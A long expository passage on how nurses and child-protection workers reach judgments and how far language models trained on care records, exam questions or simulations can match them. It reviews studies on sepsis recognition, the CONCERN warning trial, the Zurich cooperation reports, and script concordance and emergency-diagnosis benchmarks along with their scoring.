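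Nurses also reach judgments in ways other than recognition. Nemeckova, Conner and Steven (2026), in *Understanding the processes involved in sepsis recognition across clinical contexts*, interviewed 26 nurses at two hospitals in the north-east of England about sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. They found four approaches. Sometimes nurses followed a protocol, such as one that calls for treatment or investigation if a patient has two of three signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. Sometimes they listed possible causes and used urine or blood tests to rule them out. When the signs were vague or had several explanations, they tried a treatment and watched its effect. For example, a fast heartbeat that settles after pain relief was probably due to pain, while one that persists after fluids needs another explanation. In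 an emergency, they stabilised the patient before considering causes.

Individual nurses moved between these approaches as a case developed. Nurses with less than five years' experience and nurses with more than twenty described the same mixture, so there was no sign of the progression from simple to complex approaches over the years that the Dreyfus brothers' work might lead readers to expect. Experience may still help nurses choose the right approach, but the interviews can't show who was better at this.

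The protocol and the list of causes should be easiest for a language model, because hospitals and textbooks have written both down. Trying something and watching the result is harder, because the model depends on someone at the bedside to try it. *Addressing the Humans in the Delivery Room*, a 2025 review about resuscitating newborns, treats this checking as half of expertise: the expert recognises a pattern, then monitors the treatment's effect to see whether the diagnosis was right.

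Nurses also need to be able to act on what they notice. For *Challenges in Clinical Decision-Making for Nurses in Neonatal Intensive Care Unit (NICU)*, Mohammadi, Bahmanyar and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 nurses in southern Iran. Many had never been in such a unit as students, and one remembered a single course credit on newborn babies' disorders. They learned on the job, and one described learning how to decide by watching a colleague with specialist training. Yet a nurse with seven years in the unit still doubted her decisions. The nurses also worked in a culture that regarded doctors as their superiors, which discouraged them from taking part in decisions. In a unit like that, a nurse's or a machine's good judgment about a baby may never reach the person who can act on it.

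Experts in different places may also learn different things. *Unsettling Settled Knowing* reports on 24 months of observing two neonatal units from major Canadian teaching hospitals as they merged. The two staffs did the same work differently. At first they agreed to tolerate the differences, but the arrangement didn't last, and novice nurses in particular struggled to find their place in the merged unit. A model trained on writing from many hospitals would be in a similar position, because it would have learned several good ways of working and might not identify which one the people around it were using.

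### Home visits and office talk in child protection

A nurse who suspects an infection can usually ask for a blood test, but a child protection worker has no test that decisive, and the parents may have reasons to hide what is going on. Klein found that people switch from recognition to analysis when they will have to justify their actions and when parties are in dispute. Both conditions are normal in child protection, so one might expect its workers to rely mainly on analysis.

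Andrew Whittaker (2018), in *How Do Child-Protection Practitioners Make Decisions in Real-Life Situations?*, studied practitioners at work and found that they recognised familiar patterns in a referral or a family and built stories that tied the known facts together. Building stories resembles the third step of Klein's model, in which a person who is surprised looks for a better account of what is happening. A worker's story can go wrong, as the Israeli general's did, if they assume that the only explanation they can think of is the only possible one.

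Harry Ferguson accompanied social workers on home visits, and in *Walks, Home Visits and Atmospheres* (2010) he argues that visiting is physical work. A social worker takes in the smell of a home and the tension in a room, and has to move around to find things out. A worker who stays on the sofa where the parents seated them will not see the bedroom or the kitchen, or get near the child. Asking to go upstairs takes nerve when a parent is angry, so what the worker perceives depends partly on what they dare to do.

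*How Children Become Invisible in Child Protection Work* (2017), also by Ferguson, reports that most of the workers observed engaged with the children, but that in some visits the worker hardly related to the child, even though the child's safety was the reason for the visit. Ferguson argues that the hostility, the emotional strain and the amount going on in the room overwhelmed these workers. They knew they should talk to the child, so more knowledge of good practice, whether from a book or a language model, would not obviously have helped. A calm voice in an earpiece might have helped, or it might have been one more thing to cope with.

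Social workers do much of their thinking back at the office. In *Sense-making in a social work office* (2016), Duncan Helm observed how they made sense of families by talking to one another during the working day. A worker who tells a colleague about a visit has to decide what mattered in it, and the colleague may ask about something the worker overlooked. Formal supervision serves the same purpose, but a colleague at the next desk is available while the impression is fresh. However, people who share an office may also share assumptions and confirm each other's mistakes.

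A language model could join this talk more easily than any other part of child protection work, because the talk consists of words and asking a good question about somebody else's visit doesn't require having been there. But the colleague at the next desk also hears the hesitation in the worker's voice, and may have met the family. Little of the conversation reaches the case file, so a model trained on files would have few examples of it.

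### Hindsight and remembered successes

In these studies, nurses mostly describe events whose outcome they already knew. Once a nurse has learned that a baby was seriously ill, the early signs may seem clearer than they were at the time. People also like to tell stories in which they were right. *Uncovering the tacit* acknowledges that its nurses may have rationalised past judgments or described what the profession expects of them, and that it has no data on patient outcomes.

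To reduce these problems, Klein and MacGregor prefer recent incidents and use the timeline to separate what people knew at the time from what they learned later. They also look for errors as well as successes, as Militello did by asking about wrong hunches and missed cases. This helps, but a nurse can only describe a missed case if someone eventually discovered it.

*Exploring Clinical Decision-Making Competencies of Emergency Nurses in Trauma Care in Indonesia* compared what nurses said in interviews with observations of their work and hospital documents. One nurse said that she usually starts by looking at a patient's breathing, and the observations confirmed that nurses put vital signs first, as their protocols require. Observers can confirm that nurses follow a protocol more easily than that they notice a strange silence, because noticing isn't visible. Ferguson and Helm partly avoided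 this problem by being present during the work, though people may behave differently when a researcher is in the room.

A project described by the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society combined critical decision interviews with a Delphi study, which seeks consensus among experts, to design simulation training on sepsis for nursing students. Using consensus protects students from one expert's odd habits, but it doesn't correct mistakes that the experts share.

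None of this shows how often a sign appears when nothing is wrong. Suppose a unit admits 1,000 babies and 50 of them develop the bowel disease, a rate within the range that Militello gives. Suppose also that 40 of the 50 have a swelling belly first. Nurses who think back over their cases will correctly say that the sign was usually there. But if 285 of the 950 other babies have it too, only about 12 percent of the babies with a swelling belly (40 of 325) have the disease. A combination of signs can predict the disease much better. If gut signs and signs of infection occur together in 30 of the sick babies and 38 of the others, about 44 percent of the babies with both have the disease. Interviews about remembered cases can supply the counts for the sick babies, but not for the others.

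*The connection between abdominal signs and necrotizing enterocolitis* (2017) allows those figures to be checked against diagnoses, with mixed results for the nurses. Babies with the most severe disease had more abdominal signs before diagnosis, which supports the habit of adding signs together. But feed left in the stomach was largely unrelated to the disease, except in the most severe cases 36 hours before diagnosis. At the second of four levels of worry, Militello's nurses had mentioned this sign more often than any other, in half of the shifts.

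Experienced nurses at three hospitals had relied on a sign that predicted very little, and a language model that learned from their accounts would rely on it too. Mrs Hale's silent radio could be just as poor a sign. Dina would have to count the mornings when the radio was off and nothing was wrong to find out how well a silent radio predicts trouble.

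## What care records contain, and what training on them achieves

Dina's office could do the counting for her if carers noted at every visit whether the radio was on. They probably don't, because visit notes mostly list the tasks done, plus anything unusual. Even so, care organisations hold years of notes on both people who got worse and people who didn't. A model trained on these notes might learn which signs predict trouble and which are merely memorable.

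General-purpose language models have probably been trained on very few care records, because these are confidential. Stoll, Perron and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Language Models for complex assessments tasks*, worked with Swiss child protection reports. They signed confidentiality agreements, ran every model on their own secure computers and cannot share the reports. A typical model's training data will include textbooks, guidelines, online discussions among nurses and perhaps official inquiries into children's deaths, but these sources rarely describe ordinary days.

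### Parental cooperation in Zurich case reports

Child protection authorities in the canton of Zurich often appoint a social worker to advise a family and monitor the child's situation. About every two years, the social worker reports on how things have gone. Stoll and colleagues obtained 29,770 of these reports on 12,607 cases, written between 2008 and 2022. They wanted to know whether a language model could identify from a report whether each parent had cooperated.

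Judging whether a parent is cooperating is harder than finding out whether a report mentions drugs or violence. A parent may be hostile at first and start cooperating over several months, or keep every appointment while quietly resisting, and a five-page report can contain evidence pointing both ways. In the researchers' earlier method, a language model judged relevant passages picked out by a search. This was 80 percent accurate but struggled with contradictory passages and changes over time. In the new method, the researchers gave the whole report to a model that writes out its reasoning before answering. They defined a lack of cooperation in the instructions (missing agreed appointments, for example, or ignoring professionals' guidance) and told the model to judge the overall direction if the evidence conflicted. They did not train any of the models on the reports.

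To check the answers, two reviewers with social work degrees and child protection experience read 100 reports. They judged the mother and father separately and settled disagreements by discussion. The largest of three models matched 89 percent of the resulting 200 judgments, the middle one 84 percent and the smallest 80 percent. The largest model missed 8 of the 68 parents who had not cooperated, and wrongly reported a lack of cooperation for 14 of the other 132.

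The reviewers' own first judgments matched the final ones more often, 94 and 91 percent of the time, but the reviewers had an advantage because they also made the final judgments. Before discussion, they agreed with each other 86 percent of the time. The model agreed with one of them 86 percent of the time and with the other 83 percent, so on this task it was nearly as close to each reviewer as they were to each other. It's unclear how much of the improvement over the earlier method came from reasoning, because the researchers also used a different model, rewrote the instructions and let the model read the whole report.

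The largest model was right for about 93 percent of mothers but only 85 percent of fathers. Stoll and colleagues think the reports are the main reason. Earlier research found that social workers contact mothers sooner and more often, and frequently learn about fathers indirectly. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it here is weak. The largest model made only 15 errors about fathers and 7 about mothers, and the smallest model did slightly better on fathers. The two reviewers agreed with each other almost as often about fathers (85 percent) as about mothers (87 percent).

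A clearer problem with the reports is that the social workers wrote down resistance because it worried them, but mentioned cooperation only occasionally, usually while making another point. The reviewers therefore found it hard to tell reports that showed cooperation from reports that didn't mention it, so the researchers merged those two answers. The largest model's accuracy was 89 percent with the answers merged and 78 percent with them kept separate.

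A model trained on care records could easily learn to assume that a parent is doing well if the file records no concerns. That assumption is reasonable for a mother whom the social worker sees every month, but poor for a father whom nobody has phoned. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) mentions research showing that some child welfare tools have used a family's cooperativeness to predict the risk of maltreatment. Gaps in the record could therefore affect which families a service investigates.

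The 89 percent also measures how well the model read the reports, and nobody checked how the parents had actually behaved. If a mother misled the social worker, the reviewers and the model would get her behavior wrong too.

The method is very useful for counting, though. The largest model processed all the reports in about 375 hours, which the researchers estimate would take people 5,000 hours. It found a recorded lack of cooperation by at least one parent in 31 percent of cases. A home care company could use a similar method to find out how often "not herself" appears in its notes and what happened in the following week.

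### Worry that shows in nurses' charting

Nurses often recognise by intuition that a patient is getting worse, before routine measurements show it, according to *Nurses’ worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients* (Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues, 2015). A machine may still be able to learn from a worry that the nurse hasn't put into words, because worried nurses behave differently and the hospital's computers record what they do.

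*Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, 2024) gives two examples of nurses acting on concerns they don't have to write down. A nurse who has noticed subtle changes in a patient may check vital signs every two hours, although the ward's policy requires a check only every six. Another may withhold a scheduled heart drug because the patient's pulse, normally around 90, is around 60.

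Rossetti's team built a warning system called CONCERN to detect such patterns. Every hour it analyses the last 24 hours of a patient's record, including how often nurses took measurements, whether they did so at unusual times and which drugs they withheld. It then shows the patient's nurses and doctors a green, yellow or red icon. CONCERN combines many small decision trees and is not a language model. The team trained it on records from 217,166 hospital stays to predict whether a patient would deteriorate in the next day.

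Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, tested the system in 74 wards and intensive care units at four hospitals in the north-eastern United States. Half the units, chosen at random, displayed the icon for a year. The analysis covered 60,893 hospital stays. In units with the icon, 0.55 percent of patients died, compared with 0.95 percent in the others, or one death avoided for every 250 patients, according to NEJM Journal Watch. After adjustment for differences such as age and other illnesses, the risk of death was 36 percent lower. Hospital stays were about 9 percent shorter, but unplanned transfers to intensive care became 25 percent more likely, probably because staff acted sooner.

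The count of deaths includes only patients whose first recorded emergency was death, so it omits anyone who went to intensive care unexpectedly and died there. This omission can't explain the whole result, because the units with the icon had about 130 fewer deaths than they would have had at the other units' rate, but only about 60 extra transfers. How much of the benefit came from the predictions is less clear, because staff in those units also received training and a new display.

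The trial is good evidence that unspoken worry leaves traces in a record and that patients benefit when colleagues see them. It is weaker evidence that a machine can acquire a nurse's judgment, because CONCERN depends on nurses who are already worried. Rossetti says in Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* that the system would not work without nurses' decisions and expertise. If a hospital replaced the nurses' extra checks with automatic monitors, CONCERN would lose part of its signal.

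To measure how much these traces add to the usual vital signs, Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features*, used the records of 63,285 intensive care patients from a database covering 208 US hospitals. They compared three ways of predicting, 12 hours ahead, which patients would die or have a cardiac arrest:

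| Basis of the prediction | Share of deteriorating patients it caught | Share of its alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|
| A standard score based on vital signs | 24% | 12% |
| How often staff recorded observations | 23% | 19% |
| Both | 28% | 26% |

The frequency with which staff measured a patient's pulse and blood pressure was, alone, at least as useful as this simple score based on the measurements themselves. Staff's private worry may not explain all of this, since doctors' orders and unit protocols also require more frequent checks on sicker patients.

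Patients who later deteriorated averaged 37.5 heart-rate readings, compared with 24.7 for the others, but both groups averaged 1.3 notes. A simple program could therefore detect staff concern by counting the readings, while a language model that read only the notes would have to detect it from their wording.

Home care leaves fewer records, but a carer's phone may log when she arrives and leaves. Dina's would show that she stayed twelve minutes too long at Mrs Hale's. One late departure means little, but three in a week from a carer who is usually punctual might be a reason for the office to ring her.

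### Predictions from English social care files

Researchers have tried to use social workers' files to predict what will happen to children, with much less success. *Machine learning in children's services* (Clayton, Sanders and colleagues, 2021) summarises work that the same team first published in September 2020 for What Works for Children's Social Care, a research centre. The team trained models on three to seven years of records from four English councils to predict eight outcomes, such as whether a child would come into care within a year of an assessment. Some versions also used the text of social workers' reports and assessments.

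Before they began, the researchers set a pass mark of 0.65 for average precision. This measure runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the children a model ranks as most at risk are the ones who reach the outcome. None of the models reached the pass mark, which the researchers considered too low for real use. According to Community Care's *‘No evidence’ machine learning works well in children’s social care, study finds*, the models missed four out of five children at risk on average, and six out of ten of their warnings were wrong.

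Suppose that 50 children out of 1,000 will come into care. A model with those error rates would flag 25 children and be right about 10 of them. Picking 25 children at random would find only one or two, so the model has learned something. But it would also miss 40 children, and a social worker who trusted it might drop a justified concern about any of them.

The text improved some predictions and made others worse. This surprised Michael Sanders, who had found that such text helped considerably in an earlier study of a single borough. Sanders told Community Care that it probably goes out of date as councils change their computer systems and ways of working and as staff leave. One team might routinely use a phrase that another reserves for serious neglect.

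The programs that processed this text were much cruder than current language models, and the Zurich results suggest that a modern model would interpret the reports far better. But it would still be limited to what the social workers wrote. Some of the workers Harry Ferguson accompanied on home visits barely engaged with the child, so their files can't have contained much about how the child seemed.

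Moon and colleagues worked with a large Canadian child welfare agency that was worried about keeping some families' cases open for too long. They used Llama 3.1, a language model from 2024, to find case notes about the goals in a family's plan, such as a parent learning to control his anger. The researchers concluded that such tools could help workers see whether a case was progressing or departing from its plan. However, the tools failed to detect cases that called for discretionary judgment based on social work training, the cases where practitioners would have wanted help. A newer model might do better, especially if the notes contain the relevant facts and the older model failed to connect them.

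Using records in this way can also change what people enter in them. Moon and colleagues cite research in which child welfare workers changed their entries in a risk tool to work around its mistakes. The CONCERN team expected that nurses might chart differently once their charting affected a score, and originally planned to update the model every three months. A check partway through the trial showed that no update was needed. But nurses had little reason to manipulate a coloured icon, while a social worker has a strong reason to manipulate entries that could contribute to a child's removal from home.

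### Outcomes seen only for the option chosen

If a social worker has a child removed, nobody sees what would have happened at home, so the files can mislead a model even if everything in them is true. Suppose a council receives 200 referrals that look the same on paper. After visiting, the social worker feels uneasy about 40 of the homes for reasons that aren't in the file, and those 40 children go into care. The other 160 stay at home, and 8 of them later come to harm.

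| Social worker's impression | Children | Decision | Harm at home in the files | True harm if all stay and the unease is justified | True harm if all stay and the unease is groundless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneasy | 40 | Removed | Unknown | 24 | 2 |
| Not uneasy | 160 | Stayed | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| All | 200 | | | 32 (16%) | 10 (5%) |

Suppose a council removed 40 of 200 children from their homes because of unease about their safety, and 8 of the 160 who stayed came to harm. A model trained on the council's files would learn that 5 percent of such children come to harm at home. If the unease was groundless, that rate is right for all 200, and the council removed 38 children who would have been safe. If the unease was justified, and 24 of the 40 would have been harmed at home, the true rate is 16 percent. A council that trusted the model and left all 200 at home would then have 32 harmed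 children instead of 8.

The files are identical in both cases, so neither a more capable model nor more files of the same kind would help. An ordinary test on new files from the same council wouldn't reveal the problem either. The forecast of 5 percent would look very accurate, because the test could include only children who had stayed at home.

One way around this is to predict what the service did, which is always on file. All eight outcomes in Clayton and colleagues' study, such as a new referral or a child protection plan, were of this kind. But a model that predicts them well has learned to predict what the council will do, including its mistakes.

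Another way is to use outcomes that other services record. *Machine learning for prediction of childhood mental health problems in social care* did this by linking social care, health and education data for 26,820 children in Wales. Doctors can diagnose depression whether or not a child was removed from home, so fewer outcomes are missing. But the records still don't show how each child would have fared under a different decision.

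Disagreement between social workers could also help researchers estimate the effects of removing children from their families. Nordmo and colleagues found that some workers are consistently stricter than others. If a rota assigns similar families to strict and lenient workers, researchers can compare how the two groups of children fare. Since the workers differ mainly over borderline cases, the comparison gives some idea of whether removal helps in those cases. It would reveal little about children whom every worker would remove.

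The most reliable way to find out how a model's advice affects children is an experiment. A council could randomly choose which teams see the advice, without randomising the decision to remove a child, and then compare what happens to the children. Rossetti and colleagues ran a similar trial with hospital wards. They learned what happened when staff saw the warnings, which old records alone could not have shown.

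Old records can also mislead a model about nursing. If Dina rings the nurse, who finds Mrs Hale dehydrated and treats her in time, the file may show only a worried phone call and a client who was fine by Thursday. A model trained on many such files might learn that Dina's calls are usually false alarms.

### Exam questions, simulated patients and practitioners' ratings

Developers can avoid the problem of missing outcomes by training models on questions that come with answers. Khondaker, Harrington and Shehata (2025), in *The First Specialized Language Model for Nursing*, did this with NurseLLM. They started from Med42, a small language model already specialised in medicine, and trained it on about 125,000 multiple-choice questions in the style of the North American licensing exam for nurses. They then compared it with the original Med42:

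| Test | Med42 | NurseLLM |
|---|---|---|
| 1,726 exam-style questions written by nurses | under 70% | 76% |
| Nursing questions taken from existing medical tests | 70.0% | 69.8% |
| General medical questions | 72.4% | 71.0% |

The extra training improved NurseLLM's score only on questions in the same style as the training questions. It made no real difference on nursing questions from other sources, so NurseLLM may have learned more about how to take this exam than about nursing. The model also lost a little general medical knowledge, although the developers had blended it with the original model to prevent this.

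The training material also contained very little of nurses' experience. Two registered nurses drew up the list of topics, but GPT-4o, a much larger language model, wrote the questions, answers and explanations. NurseLLM was therefore trained mostly on what another model could already produce. On a separate set of questions written by GPT-4o, NurseLLM scored 91 percent, while GPT-4o-mini, a cheap general-purpose model, scored 95 percent. GPT-4o-mini may have had an advantage because a closely related model wrote the questions. Still, a care provider would want to try the best general model before paying for a specialised one.

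Conversations are closer to care work than exam questions are. Google developed AMIE, a research system for medical consultations, partly by having language models play both patient and doctor in simulated conversations. This method can produce any number of consultations without using confidential files, and the developers know the right diagnosis because they choose each patient's illness. Training on these conversations could teach a model to ask better questions. But a simulated Mrs Hale will have a silent radio only if whoever writes the simulation knows that a silent radio can matter. A simulator that learned about delirium from textbooks will probably produce patients who show the signs textbooks describe.

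Practitioners could contribute more of what they know by rating a model's replies. A nurse who can't explain what is wrong with a piece of advice may see at once that a frightened patient would take it badly. Averaging several people's ratings would even out their disagreements, but the model would still copy any mistake that most of them share. For example, fifty experienced carers might all prefer the reply that tells Dina to test Mrs Hale's urine.

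## Tests of language models on clinical judgment

Many tests of clinical judgment use a panel of practitioners' answers as the answer key, because uncertain cases have no better one. Even a large panel's key can be wrong if its members share a mistaken belief, such as one about urine tests. Other tests use the diagnosis that doctors eventually reached. Researchers have given language models both kinds of test, and the results range from about the level of a medical student to well above that of experienced physicians. Much of that range comes from differences in how examiners award marks.

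### The script concordance test

A script concordance test asks how far a new fact should shift an opinion about a case, and compares the answer with those of a panel of experts. Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008), in *Script Concordance Tests*, trace the name to a theory that clinicians organise what they know into "scripts", which link illnesses to their signs and treatments. A patient who complains of dizziness calls up one script, and each new fact makes an explanation within it more or less likely. A question about Mrs Hale might read:

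- If you were thinking of: delirium
- and you then learned that: she started new sleeping tablets on Monday
- delirium would become: much less likely (−2), less likely (−1), neither (0), more likely (+1) or much more likely (+2)

The credit for an answer depends on how many experts chose it:

credit = experts who chose this answer / experts who chose the most popular answer

If 6 of 10 experts choose +1, 3 choose +2 and 1 chooses 0, those answers earn credits of 1, 0.5 and 0.17, and the other two answers earn nothing. The final score is the average credit multiplied by 100.

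The experts themselves wouldn't score 100. On this question their average credit is (6 × 1 + 3 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.17) / 10, or about 0.77. If every question split the panel this way, a typical expert would score 77, and a model that scored 68 would be only about 9 points behind.

Fournier and colleagues keep many of the questions that writers of ordinary exams throw out because experts disagree on them. They do so because questions that split a panel moderately are better for distinguishing experienced clinicians from beginners. The answer 0, which means that a fact makes no difference, is especially hard for beginners because judging this takes experience. For important exams, they recommend a panel of at least 15 members and say that having more than 20 adds little.

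A larger panel doesn't help if most of its members are wrong. Custers (2018), in *The script concordance test*, notes that anyone who sides with a minority of the experts loses points. If nine carers out of ten thought that a positive dipstick made a urine infection more likely in an 82-year-old, and the tenth knew that it meant little, a model that gave the tenth carer's answer would earn 0.11 of a point. Guessing is less of a problem, because Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues (2018), in *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores*, calculated that random answers would score two standard deviations below the average of actual test-takers.

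### Red herrings in McCoy's 750 questions

Liam McCoy, a neurology resident at the University of Alberta, led the first large study that gave this test to language models. *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, an early version of the study, describes 750 questions from ten collections in several countries and specialties. Across those collections, 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 300 attending physicians (fully qualified specialists) had answered the questions. The version that McCoy and colleagues published in 2025 covered ten models, and PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* gives the scores of five:

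| Model | Reasons before answering | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | Yes | 67.8 |
| GPT-4o | No | 63.9 |
| OpenAI o1-preview | Yes | 58.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Yes | 55.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | Yes | 52.1 |

The reasoning models did at least as well as students on several of the collections, but not as well as senior residents or attending physicians. All the models scored much lower than they usually do on multiple-choice medical exams.

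Three of the four reasoning models in the table scored below GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before answering. PcMED Project takes this as a sign that training a model to explain its thinking may make it less flexible when a case is uncertain. University of Alberta's *Doctors still outperform AI in clinical reasoning, study shows* (2025) likewise reports that some improvements in reasoning had made models more overconfident. But the fourth reasoning model, o3, had the highest score in the table, so the others' lower scores aren't an unavoidable result of reasoning.

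The models chose −2 and +2 too often and 0 too seldom. In about 30 percent of the questions, the new fact was irrelevant and should not have changed the answer. According to The Gateway's *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds*, clinicians recognised these facts as irrelevant, while the models treated them as significant about 90 percent of the time, or in about 27 of every 100 questions overall. A model that scored zero on those 27 and full marks on the rest would score 73, so this error alone could explain a large part of the models' shortfall.

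The models may have picked up this habit from text. People who write exam questions and case reports rarely mention a fact without a reason, so a reader is usually right to treat every fact as a clue. But in one morning Dina sees a new cushion, a neighbour's car in the wrong place and a cup of cold tea, and perhaps only the tea matters.

Some of the overconfidence could come from misunderstanding the scale. *Assessment methods in medical specialist assessments in the DACH region*, a review of exams in German-speaking countries, mentions a proposal to use three points instead of five, because even expert panels can misread the five-point version. A three-point scale would stop penalising a model for answering +2 where the panel preferred +1, but would still penalise it for treating an irrelevant detail as evidence.

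All these models are now old. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) ran 61 newer models on 30 medical tests, including McCoy's public questions. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 scored highest on the tasks with checkable answers. But that ranking combines script concordance with exam questions, calculations and other tasks, so a top-ranked model could still be misled by irrelevant information.

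### Real emergency cases in ER-Reason

*ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, on similar questions about real patients. Emergency physicians turned the records of 194 patients into short sequences. Each sequence began with three to five possible diagnoses, then added new evidence one piece at a time, such as a blood result or a scan. Two other emergency physicians rated how much each piece of evidence should change the likelihood of a diagnosis, again from −2 to +2, and a third settled their disagreements. This produced 787 questions.

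The two physicians chose exactly the same answer only 52.6 percent of the time. An exact match would therefore be a harsh standard for a model, and Mehandru and colleagues used a measure that treats near misses more gently:

agreement = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

A difference of one point on the scale counts as a disagreement of 0.25, and a complete reversal from −2 to +2 counts as 1. The overall score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The best model, o4-mini, scored 0.69. GPT-5.2 scored 0.68 whether or not it reasoned first, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly worse at ranking the diagnoses when it reasoned at length.

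The models also ranked the possible diagnoses after seeing all the evidence. The two physicians' final rankings had a correlation of 0.77, where 1 means the same order. GPT-5.2's rankings matched the ranking the physicians agreed on somewhat less closely, with a correlation of 0.63.

Mehandru and colleagues then gave the models the physicians' explanations of why each piece of evidence mattered or didn't. The reasoning version of GPT-5.2 had ranked the right diagnosis first in 70 percent of cases. This rose to 86 percent with the explanation for the current step, and to 88 percent with all the earlier explanations as well. The researchers suggest that the models have enough medical knowledge but struggle to use it as evidence accumulates. However, some explanations nearly gave away the answer. For example, one physician explained that abdominal tenderness made a blood clot in the lung the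 least likely diagnosis.

In a separate condition, the researchers gave each model a short summary of the patient and all the evidence at once. Seven of the eight models chose the right diagnosis less often than when the evidence arrived in steps. This result counts against the idea that models have trouble with gradual evidence.

Researchers disagree about whether test questions should build on one another. Fournier and colleagues advise against it because a single early mistake can spoil several answers. Mehandru and colleagues chose such questions deliberately, since a doctor's early mistakes can also affect the doctor's later thinking. Their version is more like emergency medicine, but makes it harder to tell one serious error from five small ones.

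### Two studies that seem to disagree

Two studies published in April 2026 tested language models on early diagnosis. One found that the models did poorly, and the other found that a model did better than physicians.

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. As each case unfolded, a model had to select the diagnoses worth considering, then the tests to order, the final diagnosis and the treatment. According to Science-Based Medicine, a website that quotes the study's summary figures, every model failed more than 80 percent of the questions about which diagnoses to consider, while failure rates for the final diagnosis were between 9 and 39 percent.

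*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's o1-preview and its successor o1, both from 2024. On 143 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, o1-preview listed the right diagnosis 78 percent of the time and put it first 52 percent of the time. On five cases about what to do next for a patient, its median score was 89 percent. Physicians in an earlier study had scored 34 percent, or 41 percent if they could consult GPT-4.

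The most realistic experiment used the records of 76 patients from a Boston emergency department. The model o1 and two attending physicians read the same text at three points in each patient's visit and listed possible diagnoses. Two other physicians marked the lists, and could hardly ever tell which came from the machine. The table gives the number of patients for whom each list contained the right diagnosis or one very close to it:

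| Point in the visit | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 51 | 42 | 38 |
| After seeing the emergency doctor | 55 | 47 | 40 |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 62 | 60 | 53 |

The model's lead was clearest when patients arrived and the least information was available. By the time they were admitted, it was only two patients ahead of the better physician, who was seven ahead of the other.

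The two studies differ in almost every respect that could affect the result:

| | Rao and colleagues | Brodeur and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 21, with optional reasoning settings switched off | o1-preview and o1, which always reason |
| Cases | Teaching cases in stages | Published and teaching cases, plus emergency records |
| Full marks for a list of diagnoses | Every correct option and no incorrect one | The right diagnosis anywhere on the list |
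| Comparison with clinicians | None | Hundreds of physicians, mostly from earlier studies |

The scoring probably matters most. Suppose the answer key for Mrs Hale has four possible causes (infection, dehydration, constipation and the new tablets), and she turns out to have been dehydrated. One model lists all four causes and adds a stroke. Another lists only infection, dehydration and constipation. Both models would fail under Rao and colleagues' rule. Both would get full marks under the rule that Brodeur and colleagues used, as would a model that listed fifty causes including dehydration.

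All-or-nothing marking also counts a mostly correct answer as a failure. If a model judges each of a question's ten options correctly 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, it gets the whole question right only 35 percent of the time (0.9^10). On the study's separate measure of accuracy, models scored only about 21 percentage points lower on early lists than on final diagnoses, which suggests that many of the failed lists were mostly right.

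Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle too early on a single answer. Their failure rates can't establish that, because a model that listed too many possibilities failed in the same way as one that listed too few. They are right that a high score for final diagnosis can hide weaknesses elsewhere, and they devised a measure to expose them. It plots a model's accuracy in the five parts of the test as a five-sided figure and takes the area as a share of the largest possible:

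score = (a₁a₂ + a₂a₃ + a₃a₄ + a₄a₅ + a₅a₁) / 5

A model that scores 0.9 on every part gets 0.81 overall, so every model scores lower on this measure than its average accuracy. Grok 4 scored highest, at 0.78. The measure spread the models out more than plain accuracy did, but ranked them in almost the same order.

### Whether long answers earn too many marks

The scoring in Brodeur and colleagues' study has drawn the opposite criticism. A critic who writes as allenlimd argues in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* that it rewards a model for listing everything. One question on patient management asks how to investigate unexplained weight loss. Its marking scheme has 22 items worth 19 points in total and deducts nothing for unnecessary or wrong tests. A scan of the abdomen earns one point, as does asking whether the patient can afford food. In another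 experiment, the markers gave a rating of "helpful" to o1-preview's plan of more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy, for a patient with Crohn's disease, a bowel condition.

A plan with many tests means more needles, worry and time for patients, so a scoring scheme that ignores these burdens misses part of clinical judgment. A physician who orders fewer tests may also have considered the others and decided against them. Similarly, a list of twenty possible causes might earn full marks from an examiner but be useless to a carer like Dina, who has to leave at a quarter past nine.

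Long answers can't explain the whole result, however. In 101 of the journal cases, o1-preview beat a group of physicians when only the first diagnosis counted, so a long list gave no advantage. GPT-4 also tends to write at length, yet it scored 42 percent on the management questions, compared with 89 percent for o1-preview under the same marking scheme.

A second criticism is that most of the physicians had answered the questions in earlier studies, where other people marked their answers. Stricter marking in those studies might explain some of the 55-point gap on the management cases. The emergency experiment, in which the model's lead was smaller, avoids this problem because the same physicians marked the model's answers and the human answers without knowing which were which.

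Other results in the study favor the model less clearly. It was not reliably better than physicians at including "cannot-miss" diagnoses, the dangerous possibilities that a doctor must consider even if they are unlikely. On six cases that had never been made public, the model's median score was 97 percent, against 74 percent for physicians, but with so few cases the difference could still be due to chance. An early version of the study (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) was titled *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, but the published version dropped "superhuman" from the title.

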